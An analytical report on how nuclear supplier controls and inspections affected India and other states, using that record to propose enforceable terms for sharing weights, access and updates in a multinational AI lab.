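CIRUS ran without international inspection until 2010. Rajaraman estimates that it made about 9 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At that rate, it made more than 150 kilograms between 1975 and 1991, or about nineteen of the IAEA's significant quantities.

Canada and the United States still had legal claims on that plutonium, which *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the American Journal of International Law, sets out. After the test, the State Department said that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so nobody could conclusively trace the plutonium's origin. But it admitted that CIRUS had started up on American water alone, and that some of this water must still have been in the reactor when it made the plutonium for the test. According to the article, a reactor of this kind loses about 0.3 per cent of its heavy water a year,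 or roughly one tonne out of 19 over 23 years. Unless India had deliberately removed the American water, its promise to the United States still covered about eighteen-nineteenths of the plutonium. Its promise to Canada covered all of it, because Canada's decision to stop supplying did not release India.

Neither the United States nor Canada got anything from these claims. The State Department did not insist on a system for tracking the heavy water, and without inspectors at CIRUS, nobody outside India could tell how the country was using the plutonium. Canada had already stopped its supplies, so it had little left to withhold.

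Suppliers had more success in keeping inspectors at sites they already inspected. India held that all its obligations at Tarapur would end when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993. The 1987 article warned that this would free about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium from inspection, enough for 225 bombs. It also argued that the two governments could never have intended this, since American uranium delivered in the agreement's last years would have produced plutonium that no inspector ever checked. The IAEA went on inspecting Tarapur after 1993, so India did not gain this plutonium for weapons. India still needed imported fuel for the station, which probably gave it a reason to let the inspectors stay.

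But inspection had technical limits. India reprocessed fuel from the Rajasthan reactors under IAEA safeguards at its PREFRE plant. Inspectors can measure the plutonium passing through such a plant to within 1 per cent at best, and the error can reach 10 per cent in practice. If India had reprocessed the used fuel then at Tarapur, which contained 1,300 kilograms of plutonium, an error of 1 per cent would have been 13 kilograms, enough for a bomb. In October 1983 a news article disclosed that 6 kilograms were missing at PREFRE, and that India had withheld this from the IAEA until inspectors demanded details.

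### How shortages slowed India

Canada's withdrawal delayed the second Rajasthan reactor until 1981. According to the 1987 article, India accepted this expensive delay because it would not make promises to Canada about its other plants. India lost electricity and its engineers' time, but the delay had little direct effect on its supply of plutonium for bombs because the IAEA would have inspected the reactor anyway.

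The delay at Madras mattered more for weapons. Indian engineers built a power station there by copying the Rajasthan design. India's agreement with Canada did not forbid copies, so India could keep the station outside inspection. But the station needed heavy water, which only Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and China could supply, and all except China demanded inspection and peaceful use in return. India left the finished first reactor idle for two years in the early 1980s because it would not import heavy water on those terms.

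The reactor started in 1983, and the article argues that India could not have made enough heavy water for it. It compares India's output with what its reactors needed and estimates a shortfall of about 100 tonnes. It concludes that India either bought the water secretly from China or diverted it from stocks under inspection. This is an inference from estimates of Indian production, though the article calls the evidence very strong. If China sold the water, one supplier outside the group was enough to get round the controls. If India diverted it, the inspectors missed a very large quantity.

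Controls on other technologies have failed in the same way. *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes how the Soviet Union spent $17 million on nine machines that made its submarines twenty times quieter. The distance at which American crews could detect them fell from about a hundred miles to about five. The US Department of Defense estimated that compensating for this would cost $30 billion.

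In 1985 India started a second Madras reactor and Dhruva, a research reactor at Trombay based on a scaled-up CIRUS design. Dhruva produces 100 megawatts of heat, two and a half times as much as CIRUS. If it matched CIRUS's operating rate of 70 percent and its output of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would make about 23 kilograms a year. Inspectors have no access to it. The 1987 article estimated that Dhruva and the two Madras reactors together could supply about fifteen bombs a year, compared with roughly one from CIRUS.

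The article argued for tougher enforcement, and stressing that controls had worked until then helped its case. Even so, its figures suggest that the controls limited how many weapons India could have made before 1986, though they did not prevent it from making any. Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, said in the mid-1980s that India could build a bomb in "a matter of several weeks" and had been able to for ten or eleven years, a span that covers the period when suppliers were refusing it.

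India did not test again until May 1998, but it is hard to argue that suppliers were setting the pace of its weapons programme from the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at about 180 warheads at the start of 2025. Building fifteen a year from 1986 would have given it nearly 600. India used its power reactors mainly for electricity, and its governments evidently chose a smaller arsenal than the reactors could have supplied. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) treats a weapons programme as a series of decisions by leaders to speed up or turn back as money and security change. That describes India better than the idea that its government was racing for a bomb and was held back only by shortages.

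### Hesitant states and the NPT

India's test at first made some other governments less willing to join the NPT. According to O'Mahoney, the suppliers' response then pushed several of them to join. O'Mahoney's evidence on Italy and South Korea shows that Canada used uranium and reactors as leverage.

Japan had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not ratified it. In June 1974 Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka said publicly that ratification was "under serious reconsideration". The head of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center told the Americans that right-wing politicians in the ruling party now openly argued for keeping the option of a bomb, which none would have done two months earlier. The treaty's supporters had been saying that Japan risked losing American fuel if it stayed outside. The United States weakened that argument the same month by offering reactors to Egypt and Israel, which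 had not ratified the treaty either.

The United States had also privately encouraged Japan to delay ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1972 President Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that by taking its time Japan might "keep any potential enemy concerned", and then asked him to forget the remark. Kissinger assured Sato in February 1973 that American policy had not changed. Opponents of ratification in Tokyo later used reports of the conversation as proof that the Americans did not want Japan to ratify.

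Kissinger changed course after India's test. From late 1974 American officials repeatedly told Japan that they wanted it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in September 1975 Kissinger added that ratification would simplify American exports of nuclear equipment. The administration had also demanded full-scope safeguards from Egypt and Israel, which removed the impression that non-members got easier terms. Japanese industry took the London suppliers' meetings as a further sign that supplies would depend on joining the treaty. A government representative told a parliamentary committee that the stricter rules for non-members would harm Japan's nuclear power industry if Japan stayed out. Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976.

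Italy tried to keep its supplies without ratifying the treaty by asking for a waiver that would bring it under a European safeguards agreement. The other governments refused, and Italy ratified soon afterwards.

O'Mahoney argues from the dates that Canadian pressure, rather than the US Congress, led South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. Several scholars had credited Congress because a senator introduced a resolution in March to hold up a reactor loan. But the Canadian cabinet had made ratification a condition of its reactor sale on 19 December 1974, and the Canadian foreign minister told Seoul this in a letter on 6 January. South Korean ministers agreed on 23 January to recommend ratification. By 26 February, nine days before the senator introduced the resolution, a Canadian diplomat had learned that President Park Chung-hee had decided to ratify.

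This evidence is unusually good because it shows what officials knew and when, but it has limits. O'Mahoney studied three countries that ratified the treaty, while Argentina, also under pressure from Canada, stayed outside it for two more decades. South Korea continued its weapons programme after ratifying, until December 1976, and O'Mahoney accepts that American threats and a lack of technical progress ended it. He also finds that the US government has received too much credit for other ratifications. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test.

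*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) reaches a similar conclusion, using case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the treaty. Both offers to members and threats to non-members require suppliers to treat the two groups differently, but the London guidelines of the 1970s applied the same rules to both. The incentive to join came from individual suppliers, mainly Canada and the United States, until the whole suppliers' group required full-scope safeguards in 1992.

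### Comparing many countries

A few well-documented cases cannot show whether the rules worked in general, so political scientists have compared many countries over time. Their studies mostly test the idea behind the rules, that supplying nuclear technology helps weapons spread.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements. It finds that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* looks at a narrower category, what he calls sensitive assistance (transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology and of bomb designs), and also finds that imports helped nuclear weapons spread. If either is right, suppliers should be able to slow proliferation by withholding technology.

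Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues immediately disputed Fuhrmann's argument in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2010). Nicholas Miller carried out the most detailed test of a related claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He examined whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb, using country-years (one country in one year) from 1954 to 2000. The number of weapons programmes in each group can be calculated from his percentages.

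| Definition of an energy programme | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme with an energy programme | Annual chance without one | Weapons programmes started with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% | 1 and 14 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 4 and 11 |

The comparison rests on about fifteen weapons programmes, so three countries that were still building their first power reactor when they began seeking the bomb are enough to reverse the result. Miller also ran nine statistical models. Most accounted for differences such as wealth and industry, and some also included rivalries and alliances. None showed a statistically clear link between energy programmes and seeking weapons, and in seven of them countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons. In one model that favoured the older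 view, those countries had 40 per cent higher odds, but industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. Miller acknowledges that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases.

He also found that four of the nine countries that had nuclear energy programmes when they sought weapons got them, compared with three of the eight that had none.

Miller argues that nuclear power gives a country the technical means to build a bomb, but that governments opposed to proliferation have made those means harder to use, partly through export rules. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence, and most need imported fuel. When he wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the suppliers' group. In the 1970s the United States opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South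 Korea and Taiwan, and each time it at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or winning tighter safeguards. His statistics fit this explanation, but they would look the same if power reactors had never made governments more interested in building bombs.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they count different things. The agreements Fuhrmann counts cover training, materials and research, and more than twenty of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never began to build a power station. Miller leaves out research reactors because many countries that own one, such as Denmark, Greece and Peru, never went on to nuclear power. That is reasonable for his question, but it excludes sales of research reactors like CIRUS, which gave India its plutonium.

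### Did the suppliers' group make the difference?

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) tests the effect of the suppliers' cooperation more directly. She used documents from twenty archives to trace who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She argues that buyers get dangerous technology when sellers compete, and that the great powers can stop this by organising the sellers into a cartel. She says the United States and the Soviet Union did so once their relations improved in the mid-1970s.

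Seven of the ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons acquired them by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after that. The first seven include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had the bomb before other countries could buy reactors on a market. Without those three, the drop is smaller, from four countries by 1974 to two between 1975 and 1990 and one after that.

| Period | New nuclear-armed states | Without the first three | Average years per new state, without the first three |
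|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | 1 | 24 |

By this count, the pace hardly changed when the suppliers began to meet. It fell only after the Cold War, by which time they had also adopted full-scope safeguards and controls on dual-use items. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone can't show that the rules caused the decline.

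Gheorghe's better argument is based on the countries that tried and stopped. She counts twelve between 1975 and 1980 that either wanted nuclear weapons or were "hedgers", countries that build the means to make a bomb quickly without making one. Their number then declined, and by 2014 she saw only Saudi Arabia still trying to become a hedger. She believes many of the others would have succeeded if the group had not existed. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975.

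She calls the group highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with its record. Its guidelines only asked members to show restraint in selling such plants, West Germany went ahead with its sale to Brazil, and the full group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Her own account of South Korea shows how much depended on pressure outside the meetings.

South Korea wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France, which together would have given it plutonium. American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have a weapon within ten years. The Ford administration first offered it a share in a multinational reprocessing centre instead, but this encouraged Seoul to play the suppliers off against one another. It then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it received compensation, Canada threatened to withhold its reactor, and Washington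 threatened to stop financing the American reactors and to end all nuclear trade. In January 1976 South Korea began to back down. It still ran small enrichment experiments, but its new president had ended the effort by 1981.

South Korea gave in because it had no sellers left and risked losing its power stations. The governments that pressured it all belonged to the new group, but they bargained with it directly, when the group had only just agreed on its guidelines. The group may have made that bargaining easier by getting France to join the talks.

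ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, held a roundtable on Miller's later work. Two reviewers thought Miller concentrated on the countries that wanted the bomb and neglected those that sold the technology, a complaint that Gheorghe's research helps to answer. A third, Andrew Coe, thought Miller overlooked the Soviet Union, which had worked with the United States against proliferation.

### The countries that never asked

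All these studies face a selection problem, because the cases researchers can observe are not a representative sample of the cases the rules affected. Suppliers' refusals are recorded only when a country makes a request. A country that expects refusal may never ask to buy a reprocessing plant, or may give up the idea of a bomb before it has a programme that researchers could count.

Suppose ten governments are considering nuclear weapons, and six of them depend heavily on trade with the United States. Washington credibly threatens to cut off trade with any country that starts a programme. Those six drop the idea, while the other four go ahead and continue even after Washington punishes them. A researcher who counts only the punishments would find that all four failed, although the threat prevented six of the ten possible programmes.

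*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that American sanctions have discouraged countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the sanctions into law and they became credible. Miller combined data on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that countries have started programmes at a lower rate since the sanctions became credible, but that sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way. The governments that still went ahead were isolated and had little to lose. The congressional auditors who reviewed the 1978 act found no apparent impact on the countries that worried them most, but they had seen only the cases where sanctions failed.

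Miller's argument explains why a policy that looks like a failure might be working. But the argument is hard to disprove, since every country that never sought a bomb can count as a success. He partly addresses this problem by predicting that the threat should deter the countries that depend most on the United States for trade and security. O'Mahoney's dates weaken one piece of the case because they show that Canada, not Congress, got South Korea to ratify the NPT, but they support the wider idea that dependence made countries give way.

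Suppliers create a second distortion when they choose their customers. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers sign nuclear agreements mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with friendly countries, and finds very little evidence that worries about proliferation guide them. Many friendly countries that want help also have dangerous neighbours, which give them a reason to want a bomb. Countries with nuclear agreements could therefore be more likely to have weapons programmes even if the agreements had no effect. Fuhrmann's finding that assistance mattered most in threatened countries is consistent with both his own argument and this alternative.

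A country may also seek nuclear technology because it already wants a bomb. South Korea decided to pursue a weapon and then tried to buy reactors and a reprocessing plant. In his study of power stations, Miller tries to allow for this by comparing each country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next, but governments may plan both many years ahead.

In research on the NPT, data on completed sales also fail to capture threats that worked. Fuhrmann found that, on average, joining the treaty did not make a country more likely to receive nuclear technology, and in some tests made it less likely. This does not prove that suppliers failed to reward members. O'Mahoney responds that Canada and the United States threatened to cut off non-members in all three of his cases, but never had to do it because the countries ratified.

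### Centrifuges without suppliers

R. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear specialist, doubts that suppliers can control centrifuges, the technology that now matters most. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports on his study of 21 centrifuge programmes, in which he argued that the focus on restricting technology was failing. He found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges itself, and that most countries that developed them without foreign help did so undetected. Centrifuges need no reactor and give off few signs that outsiders can detect. Jenkins, a former British diplomat, summarised Kemp's advice as relying less on supply restrictions and more on influencing governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

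Kemp's argument is strongest about the future, because industrial skills keep spreading and each decade more countries can do without a supplier. It explains less well what the countries that caused the most alarm did. Pakistan began with designs A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco, and North Korea and Iran then got enrichment technology from Pakistan. Iraq also had foreign help. If these governments could easily have built centrifuges at home, they would have had little reason to risk buying abroad. The inverter case also suggests this, since foreign appeals forced Pakistan to make parts itself, which took longer.

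Gheorghe cites Iran and North Korea as evidence that the suppliers' controls worked, because both had to buy from a country outside the group. They did buy there, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

### Self-reliance and resentment

Critics of export controls argue that refusing to sell to a country can make it harder to influence. India offers the best evidence. In the 1950s it could choose among suppliers. It bargained with both Britain and France, and took a British design for its first research reactor, APSARA, on terms that gave it more control than the French had offered. An American company, Vitro International, helped design the Trombay reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a US licence. Once suppliers attached stricter terms, India built its own heavy-water plants and copied the Canadian reactor design. When the United States sought a new agreement in 2005, India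 had eight power reactors that it could keep outside inspection and that no foreign government could shut down.

India had wanted nuclear self-reliance long before 1974, and its engineers were already doing much of the work themselves. Export controls may have sped up the shift, but much of the knowledge behind it came from earlier foreign sales. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* goes further and argues that nothing in the programme was truly home-grown, since almost every important plant was imported, copied from an import or built to a foreign design.

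Whether export controls weaken suppliers' influence depends on when suppliers impose them. Canada's dealings with South Korea and India showed that a threat to cut off supplies can work while the buyer still needs them, but a cutoff achieves little once the buyer can make them itself.

The effect of resentment is harder to measure. Indian leaders had long described the treaty and IAEA inspections as ways for countries with nuclear technology to keep it from those without. In Pakistan, the Canadian cutoff reinforced a sense of unequal treatment. This resentment probably made it easier for both governments to defend their programmes at home. However, both Miller and Gheorghe find that the number of new weapons programmes declined after the suppliers organised, which suggests that resentment did not create many.

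Pressure can still be counterproductive once a programme exists. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) examines what leads countries to cut back existing programmes, even if they do not end them. She finds that offers of lasting cooperation work best and that some coercive policies risk making matters worse. This is consistent with the case of South Korea, which gave up the reprocessing plant and kept its power stations, its loans and its alliance with the United States.

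### Where the studies agree

These scholars use different methods, but they treat a country's motive as essential. Fuhrmann finds that assistance matters most when a country feels threatened, and Gheorghe assumes that her buyers want a bomb for their security. Kemp's advice to work on motives follows from the same view. Suppliers can make a weapon harder to build, but most countries that could have built one never tried. Miller counts 28 such countries with nuclear energy programmes.

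Most of these scholars also regard enrichment and reprocessing as more dangerous than reactors. Kroenig's statistics concern those technologies, and Gheorghe judges a cartel by whether it stops their sale. Kemp agrees that enrichment is decisive, and doubts only that suppliers can keep it scarce. Their view supports the American attempt in 1975 to put the strictest conditions on enrichment and reprocessing plants. It also suggests that the most harmful compromise in the guidelines was settling for the weak word "restraint".

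The findings on timing also agree. Miller finds that sanctions deter countries that have not begun a weapons programme but fail against those that have. O'Mahoney shows that Canada won promises from countries still waiting for uranium or a reactor. India, which already had the plutonium, plants and designs, was delayed by some years but kept its programme.

Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. Gheorghe thinks that without the suppliers' group, many of the dozen candidates of the late 1970s would have become nuclear powers or come close. Kemp's evidence suggests that several of them could have built centrifuges unaided if they had wanted a bomb badly enough. We can't observe what would have happened without the rules, and because only ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, a few different outcomes would change any estimate.

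## What a joint AI lab could settle before it shares anything

Canada won promises from Italy and South Korea while they were still waiting for uranium or a reactor, but failed to win them from India, which already had its plutonium. The founders of a joint AI lab, in which several states would develop advanced AI together and share the results, would likewise have the most bargaining power over one another before the lab had made anything to share.

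The partners in a joint lab would mostly share files and know-how. Developers train an AI model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model or train it further for a new purpose. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the file costs almost nothing.

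On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a joint AI lab, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private investment. It will be non-profit, and private backers have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The founders have until then to settle any terms they have left open.

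### Proposals for a joint lab

The strictest plan came from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of computation, and its member states would forbid such training everywhere else. Any country could join the ban, but few would take part in the most advanced research. The lab would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Members would share in the benefits, which are expected to begin with scientific advances such as new medical treatments. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan, with a worldwide cap on computing.

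Other plans take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* asked for €30–35 billion over three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. A later blueprint from the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, would leave final control with the member countries. The first members would be the states of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later at lower tiers, to protect sensitive technology.

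*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that could not reach the frontier alone. The partnership's main promise to members is guaranteed access to its models. The founders would choose whether to license the models to members, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these methods. The memo focuses on why states should join and includes little about how they would leave.

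An article in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private lab that would train general models and give them away. Participating firms and national labs could then move up to 70 per cent of their spending on basic training to other work. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* is trying a version of this on a small scale. In September 2026 it reported that organisations in three countries had trained shared models at four sites by exchanging weights, without moving any site's training data.

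The most detailed terms are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip-making. The US would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Countries that stayed outside but kept to this limit would be "in good standing" and could buy hosted access to some models. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. The draft has no clause on how a member leaves.

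Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. According to the report, Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after the US decided to seek partners. Members put in capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to all inventions and technical data. The report leaves enforcement, and how to keep dangerous technology from spreading, to future work. One reader commented on an online forum's copy of the report that preventing this spread might be impossible in a multinational project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

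### What the lab could withhold later

The Tarapur reactors needed fuel every year, which gave their supplier continuing leverage that Canada lacked at CIRUS. Similarly, only some of what an AI lab might share would leave it with leverage over the recipient.

| What a member receives | Can the lab withhold it later? | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, once the member has a usable copy | Separated plutonium |
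| Code and training methods | No | Reactor blueprints |
| Trained staff | Only by refusing new places | Indian engineers trained in Canada |
| New versions of a model | Yes, until delivery | The next load of fuel |
| Computing power | Yes, if the chips are outside the member's control | Enrichment in another country |
| Hosted access | Yes, within days | Electricity from a foreign power station |

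With hosted access, the model runs on the lab's computers. The member sends questions and receives answers, and the weights never leave. A state can stop this quickly, as the US government did in June 2026. On Friday 12 June it sent Anthropic, an American AI company, an export control directive barring foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been on sale for three days. Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that officials had found ways round the models' safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign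 access to Anthropic’s top models*. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

Whether a lab can cut off a member's computing power depends on where the chips are. It can close the member's account on a shared computer, but chips in the member's own country will keep working for years. Forethought would spread the project's data centres across the founding countries and give each founder's leaders a "kill switch" for them. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the encrypted file, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. If engineers can make this work, the lab could withhold the weights. But the model normally has to be unlocked to run, and a government that controls the data centre might be able to copy it then.

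Staff are harder to control. MAGIC's researchers would sign secrecy agreements backed by prison terms, and clauses barring them from similar projects after they left. A court can enforce such a clause against someone who moves to a rival company, but it would be much less useful against an engineer who goes home to work for his own government, as A. Q. Khan did after his time with Urenco.

Access to new versions is probably the lab's best long-term hold over its members, because models improve so fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that the best models can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. It estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a member that left with a copy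 and got no updates for eleven months would be 11 ÷ 3.6, or about three, doublings behind. If its copy could complete a 27-hour task, the longest METR reports for public models, the lab's newest model could complete one of about 27 × 8 = 216 hours, or more than five working weeks.

The departing member would probably do better than this calculation suggests. It could train its copy further with its own chips and returning staff, or switch to openly released models. Abecassis and colleagues estimate in one place that these are more than six months behind the best closed models, and in another that they are only three months behind for certain capabilities. At METR's rate, a six-month lag is about 1.7 doublings, so the lab's models could complete tasks about three times as long as the member's could, instead of eight times. The calculation also assumes that the lab keeps pace with the leaders.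 EFAI's initial funding is less than the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a single leading training run in 2027, so unless it receives much more, its new versions may be worth little to a member thinking of leaving.

Losing access to updates also limits some dangers less than others. A government that wants the best model for its economy loses something every month it goes without updates. But a copy that can already help someone design a biological weapon will still be able to when better models exist, though defences may improve. The lab should therefore decide what to share based on the harm a copy could do without further updates.

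### Terms on use and inspection

The proposals contain parts of the terms that nuclear suppliers lacked. Any point below that doesn't name a proposal is inferred from the nuclear record, and the people who wrote the proposals may disagree with it.

A joint AI lab would first need a defined list of forbidden uses. Words such as "defensive", "civil" and "research" could cause the same quarrel in AI as the undefined "peaceful purposes" did in India's contracts. A model that finds software flaws helps a member both repair its own systems and break into other people's, and the search looks the same either way. Canada later avoided the question of purpose by banning any nuclear explosive. An AI lab could similarly ban acts that an outsider can recognise, such as training a model on methods for making pathogens more dangerous, or using one to enter a foreign computer network without its owner's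 consent.

Forethought's draft treaty sets a numerical limit on training, which inspectors could in principle check. But it defines "beneficial" AI partly as AI that is "broadly beneficial to society", which is no clearer than "peaceful". Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership they propose to strengthen members' armed forces, so its founders would have to say which military uses they allowed instead of banning them all. The founders could also appoint a panel to rule on doubtful cases, since Washington and India had nowhere to take their dispute over the heavy-water contract. A doubtful use would be forbidden until the panel ruled on it.

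Inspection should cover all of a member's frontier AI work (its most advanced projects), including projects that use nothing from the lab. Under a narrower rule, like facility safeguards, the lab could indirectly help a secret project, because a member could use the lab's models for its civil service and hospitals and move its own chips and researchers to that project.

MAGIC's members would have cloud companies block oversized training runs and would keep a directory of advanced chips. Under Forethought's draft, members training above the limit would accept oversight to confirm that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated project to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI. Such checks have some political support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*,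 reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspectorate and a development partnership as separate institutions. Separating them would help because a lab that also inspected its members would have to report on the governments that fund it.

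Iraq's secret enrichment shows why a right to inspect declared sites is not enough. AI training may be easier to hide than enrichment, because Project Tapestry has shown that several small sites can train a model together. Suppose a member splits a run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations evenly across four sites. The run exceeds Forethought's limit, but an inspector at any one site would see only 3 × 10^26 operations, less than a third of the limit. Inspectors would need to find all four sites and get records from each. They could compare what chip sellers report shipping with what each member reports receiving, as the IAEA does with nuclear equipment under its Additional Protocol.

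The terms would also have to cover derived models, since India's copies of the Rajasthan reactors were not covered by Canada's terms. A member can derive a model by training the lab's weights further, or by distillation, which means asking an existing model a great many questions and training a new model on the answers. Distillation also works through hosted access. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* describes an accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot built its Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable 5. Reactor suppliers had a similar problem with plutonium, a valuable by-product that the buyer kept even when the supplier controlled the fuel.

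A lab could borrow the contamination principle and apply the lab's terms to any model that a member trains using its weights or answers. Because the connection would be hard to prove, the lab could presume one, as the London guidelines did for copied plants, but for two or three years instead of twenty. The member could then use its training records to show that its model was independent. If the rule covered every derived model, it would bring thousands of harmless products under inspection and discourage local firms from building on the shared models, which Abecassis and colleagues want them to do. A threshold of computing power or tested capability would limit the rule to the few models that matter.

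### What happens after a breach

Penalties in nuclear trade usually depended on a political decision. The 1978 American law allowed waivers, and the suppliers exempted India in 2008. A joint lab could make penalties automatic. If a member refused inspectors for a set number of days, or trained above the limit without approval, it would lose hosted access and stop receiving new versions until the other members voted to restore them. Speed matters more for AI than it did for reactors, because the 1978 law allowed up to 240 days for a contested export, and at METR's rate the length of the tasks a leading model can complete would more than quadruple in that time.

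Automatic penalties can also punish the innocent, because inspectors make mistakes and a rival could fake evidence of a breach. Those cut off by the June 2026 order lost access overnight and were given no reason. So the suspension should come with written grounds and a short deadline, perhaps thirty days, for an independent finding. Hosted access suits this design because the lab can restore it if the inspectors were wrong.

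An accused member should have no vote on its own case. Under the London group's consensus rule, an accused member could have blocked any response. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for enforcement. Members other than the United States would together hold only 48 per cent, so they couldn't enforce the treaty against it. If the accused member couldn't vote, two-thirds of that 48 per cent, or 32 percentage points, would be enough.

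The draft treaty might also let the US pass major decisions alone. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If the count leaves out their shares and any unsold ones, the US could at first hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would prevent this, but the text of the draft treaty omits that condition.

A government that supplies most of the chips and money may refuse to give up its vote. Forethought argues that the plan is feasible because other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, while Washington would make the rest from day to day. The plan's safeguards against American defection, kill switches and divided weights, don't depend on a vote. But they are too drastic to use against a member that has only kept inspectors waiting, since switching off a data centre stops everyone's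 work there. A partnership of bridge powers would have no member with a majority, so the rule against voting on one's own case should be easier to agree there.

### Changing the rules

Nuclear suppliers exempted existing contracts from their new rules, and China still relies on that exemption in Pakistan. An AI lab that signed a separate licence for each model could create the same problem every few months, leaving each version under different old terms. Members could instead agree at the start that later rules would apply to earlier transfers. India's fuel contract for Tarapur had such a clause, but one side wrote the changes and the other had to accept them. States would more readily accept changes they could vote on, and Forethought's draft moves slightly in that direction by letting the organisation adjust the training limit as technology advances.

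Even a rule that covers earlier transfers can only impose new duties on members. A member can promise to delete a model that the lab now considers dangerous, but inspectors can't confirm that it has deleted every copy. For leverage, the lab will have to rely on whatever it can still withhold from that member.

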